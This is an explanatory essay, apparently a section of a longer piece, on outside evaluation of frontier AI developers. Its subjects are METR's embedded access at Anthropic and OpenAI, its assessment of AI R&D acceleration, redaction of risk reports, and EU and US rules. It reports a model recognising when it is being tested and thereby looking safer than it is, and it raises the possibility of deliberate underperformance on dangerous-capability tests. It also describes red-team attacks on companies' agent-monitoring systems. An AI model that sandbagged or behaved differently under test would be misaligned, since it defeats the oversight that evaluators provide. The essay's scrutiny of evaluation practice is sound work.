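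A framework also needs a rule for unclear evidence. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, although it hadn't established that the model could do so. This distinction matters because tests of dangerous abilities are often small. Suppose the threshold is 50% on 30 tasks and a model scores 40%. The standard error is 8.9 points, so the 95% range runs from about 22% to 58%, and the company can't show whether the model is above or below the threshold.

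The company developing the model makes the final judgement. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. Anthropic has a responsible scaling officer, co-founder Sam McCandlish. Outsiders can supply evidence and criticise the decision, but they cannot make it under either company's framework.

### When a low score suits the developer

A developer wants its model to score high in a launch announcement, but may prefer a low score on a test of a dangerous ability, because a high one may bring expensive safeguards, a delay or bad publicity. The selection bias described earlier then makes the chosen score too low instead of too high. If a developer tries five equally good settings on 200 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 50%, the lowest of five independent scores will be about 4 points too low on average.

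Developers can underestimate a model's dangerous abilities without intending to. They have a good reason to look for a fault in the test harness when a model does surprisingly badly on a programming benchmark, but less reason when it does badly at designing a pathogen.

Weak elicitation can lower a score much further, since a crude harness can make a capable model fail nearly every task. A test that allows only one attempt would also understate the danger, because a hacker can usually try again. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

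METR raised this problem after testing OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini before their release in 2025. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reports that METR had less time than for an earlier model and expected more elicitation to raise the scores. Its results were therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what the models could do. METR also said that testing before release isn't enough on its own to manage risk.

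Developers can reduce the problem by trying to make a model dangerous. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, because anyone could do the same after the release. METR reviewed the method and recommended changes. But a developer can also choose not to look for risks. METR acknowledged in a note on disclosure, summarised by PulseAugur, that a duty to share information about risks could discourage companies from discovering them.

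Test results can also be misleading if a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the model could often distinguish tests from real use, even when it didn't mention this in its reasoning. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common, so the ordinary tests had probably made the model look somewhat safer than it was. This evidence concerns the model's behaviour, but a model that deliberately did badly on a test of dangerous abilities would also look safer than it was.

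### From early access to a desk in the office

At first, outside evaluators mainly tested models that were about to be released. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, that it had worked with the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Evaluators received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates. For GPT-5, outside tests covered long autonomous tasks, deception, hacking and planning laboratory work.

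Testing a model doesn't show how its developer reached its conclusions about risk, so METR began reviewing the reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided both redacted and unredacted drafts. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), when METR reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6, it also saw five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

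These reviews can find faults that a test of the model would miss. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found the published evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that had too few respondents and overly coarse answer options, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion only because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

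In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, in a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents, and in a later exercise another worked with a Redwood Research employee to test OpenAI's. They found new weaknesses in both companies' systems.

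In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". He compared this to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that METR had begun this work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have Anthropic equipment, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but it can't veto METR's findings, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) points out. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

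OpenAI announced its own programme in mid-November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay does little harm to a general study of safety practices, but a warning about a particular model could be useless if it appears after the model's release.

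### How fast was Anthropic's research accelerating?

METR's largest published assessment from inside a company concerns a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If models help build their successors, abilities could grow faster than people can test them and prepare safeguards. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the two conditions in Anthropic's framework:

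1. Anthropic observes or expects that its models are improving twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The acceleration plausibly comes from AI doing research, rather than from growth in computing power or other inputs.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

METR's team worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. The team assessed Anthropic's measurements rather than repeating them. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026)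 reports that it neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is a little under 40%. The interval covers only errors in the models' scores, so this calculation leaves out much of the uncertainty. Different assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and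 METR found that most fitted the data about equally well.

When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4, possibly because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. Applying a safety threshold now depends partly on knowing how closely developers tune their models to benchmarks.

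Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate. Data on unreleased models made that explanation much less plausible and strengthened the case for a lasting acceleration. Outsiders who watched only product launches would have had weaker evidence of the change.

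METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said staff used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, but now tried far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

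In an informal poll, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra shows how this could be consistent with models improving only twice as fast. Progress comes from better algorithms as well as more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress, and she uses a range of 2 to 3 times. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, then

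*rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiments)*

If computing power for experiments stays the same, tripling the rate requires nine times as much labour, so the full range is about 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the figure to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The match with the staff poll is encouraging but weak evidence, because her result depends on several rough assumptions and staff voted with emoji reactions, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

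### The August report and the November decision

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

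The public wording accurately described the central estimate. But the uncertainty was many times larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2, so readers got a much firmer impression than Anthropic's own analysis supported. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

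METR published both documents on 5 November. In the same week, Anthropic said in the prospectus for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the prospectus to say that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

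The two statements are compatible because the threshold covers progress Anthropic expects as well as what it has observed. Nothing public establishes whether METR's findings influenced the decision. Anthropic also had mixed incentives, because meeting a safety threshold can bring new obligations and criticism, but evidence of fast progress may appeal to potential investors.

Readers can check parts of this account, but not the most important parts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could say where it relied on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

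| Conclusion | What the public can examine | What readers have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores rose about 1.9 times as fast | The estimate, its range and the effect of different methods | Anthropic's tests of its unreleased models |
| AI caused most of the acceleration | METR's rough figure of 80% and some comments from staff | METR's main reasons |
| No obvious bottleneck will prevent further acceleration over the next year | The conclusion | The analysis of possible bottlenecks |
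| The August report understated the acceleration | The public wording, short private quotations and the figure of 1.97 | The rest of the private report |
| Anthropic has met its threshold | The two conditions and the statement to investors | The forecasts behind the statement |

METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### What access can and cannot establish

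Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results of outside evaluations useful now that leading companies have promised outsiders access to their operations. An announcement that evaluators have access gives the public no information about risk. To provide that information, evaluators have to examine something that could have changed their conclusion, then explain what they found and what they couldn't see. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, making the related point that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

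By this standard, METR's review of the February report gave the public good evidence, because anyone could compare its criticisms of the staff survey with Anthropic's published argument. The November assessment is harder to judge. Its public part supports the claim that there was some acceleration, but doesn't firmly establish whether the rate had doubled or why. METR saw much more, but says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Full publication might therefore have shown readers that the experts were uncertain, but not settled the question.

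Anthropic says it keeps information confidential mainly because some of it could help people misuse AI and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to speed up their research. That could make matters worse if the danger is that AI research is accelerating too quickly.

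That is a good reason to withhold training methods and perhaps the analysis of bottlenecks, but it hardly justifies the wording of the August report. Anthropic could have told the public that it might already have exceeded a factor of 2 without revealing anything about how it trains models. A company that decides what is confidential can also redact information that is merely embarrassing, and readers can't easily tell the difference.

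Disclosing evidence to a smaller group would avoid some of these problems. METR's note on disclosure suggests sharing sensitive material with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full assessment and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. A second group of experts could then check METR's reasoning without competitors learning the details.

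The evaluators' independence is a separate problem. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, too many social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of these companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

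METR has since shown that it will criticise Anthropic publicly, and it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which should help with staffing. But in its reviews of both the February and the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the current risk was low, so these cases can't show whether the arrangement would last if evaluators found a valuable model too dangerous to release. Gyges's point about authority also still applies, because METR can publish an objection but can't delay a release, and the evaluators who now work inside the companies are there by invitation.

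### What the law requires

Most of this access is voluntary. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, though this pledge is weaker than a legal duty.

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside tests. Its AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta declined. Signatories promise that qualified independent evaluators will test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. A company can skip the independent tests if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if the company has looked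 for suitable evaluators and found none.

The code also requires testers to use state-of-the-art elicitation methods, so that they avoid underestimating a model and reduce the chance that it deceives them. They must match the effort that realistic misusers could manage. The company sends its full report to the EU's AI Office, but it only has to publish a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The public may therefore not see the evaluators' findings.

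California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies to disclose their use of outside evaluators but doesn't require them to use any. Its strictest rules apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies have to publish a safety framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they also have to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, if at all. They can redact trade secrets, but they have to describe what they redacted and why, as far as they can, and keep the full text for five years.

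Congress hasn't passed a comparable law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so the developer would no longer have the final say on whether it was safe enough.

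The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators would have the legal authority that METR lacks, and a company couldn't end their access by cancelling an agreement. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Anthropic says its research is already accelerating, so the evaluators would probably be assessing much more capable models than the ones METR assessed.
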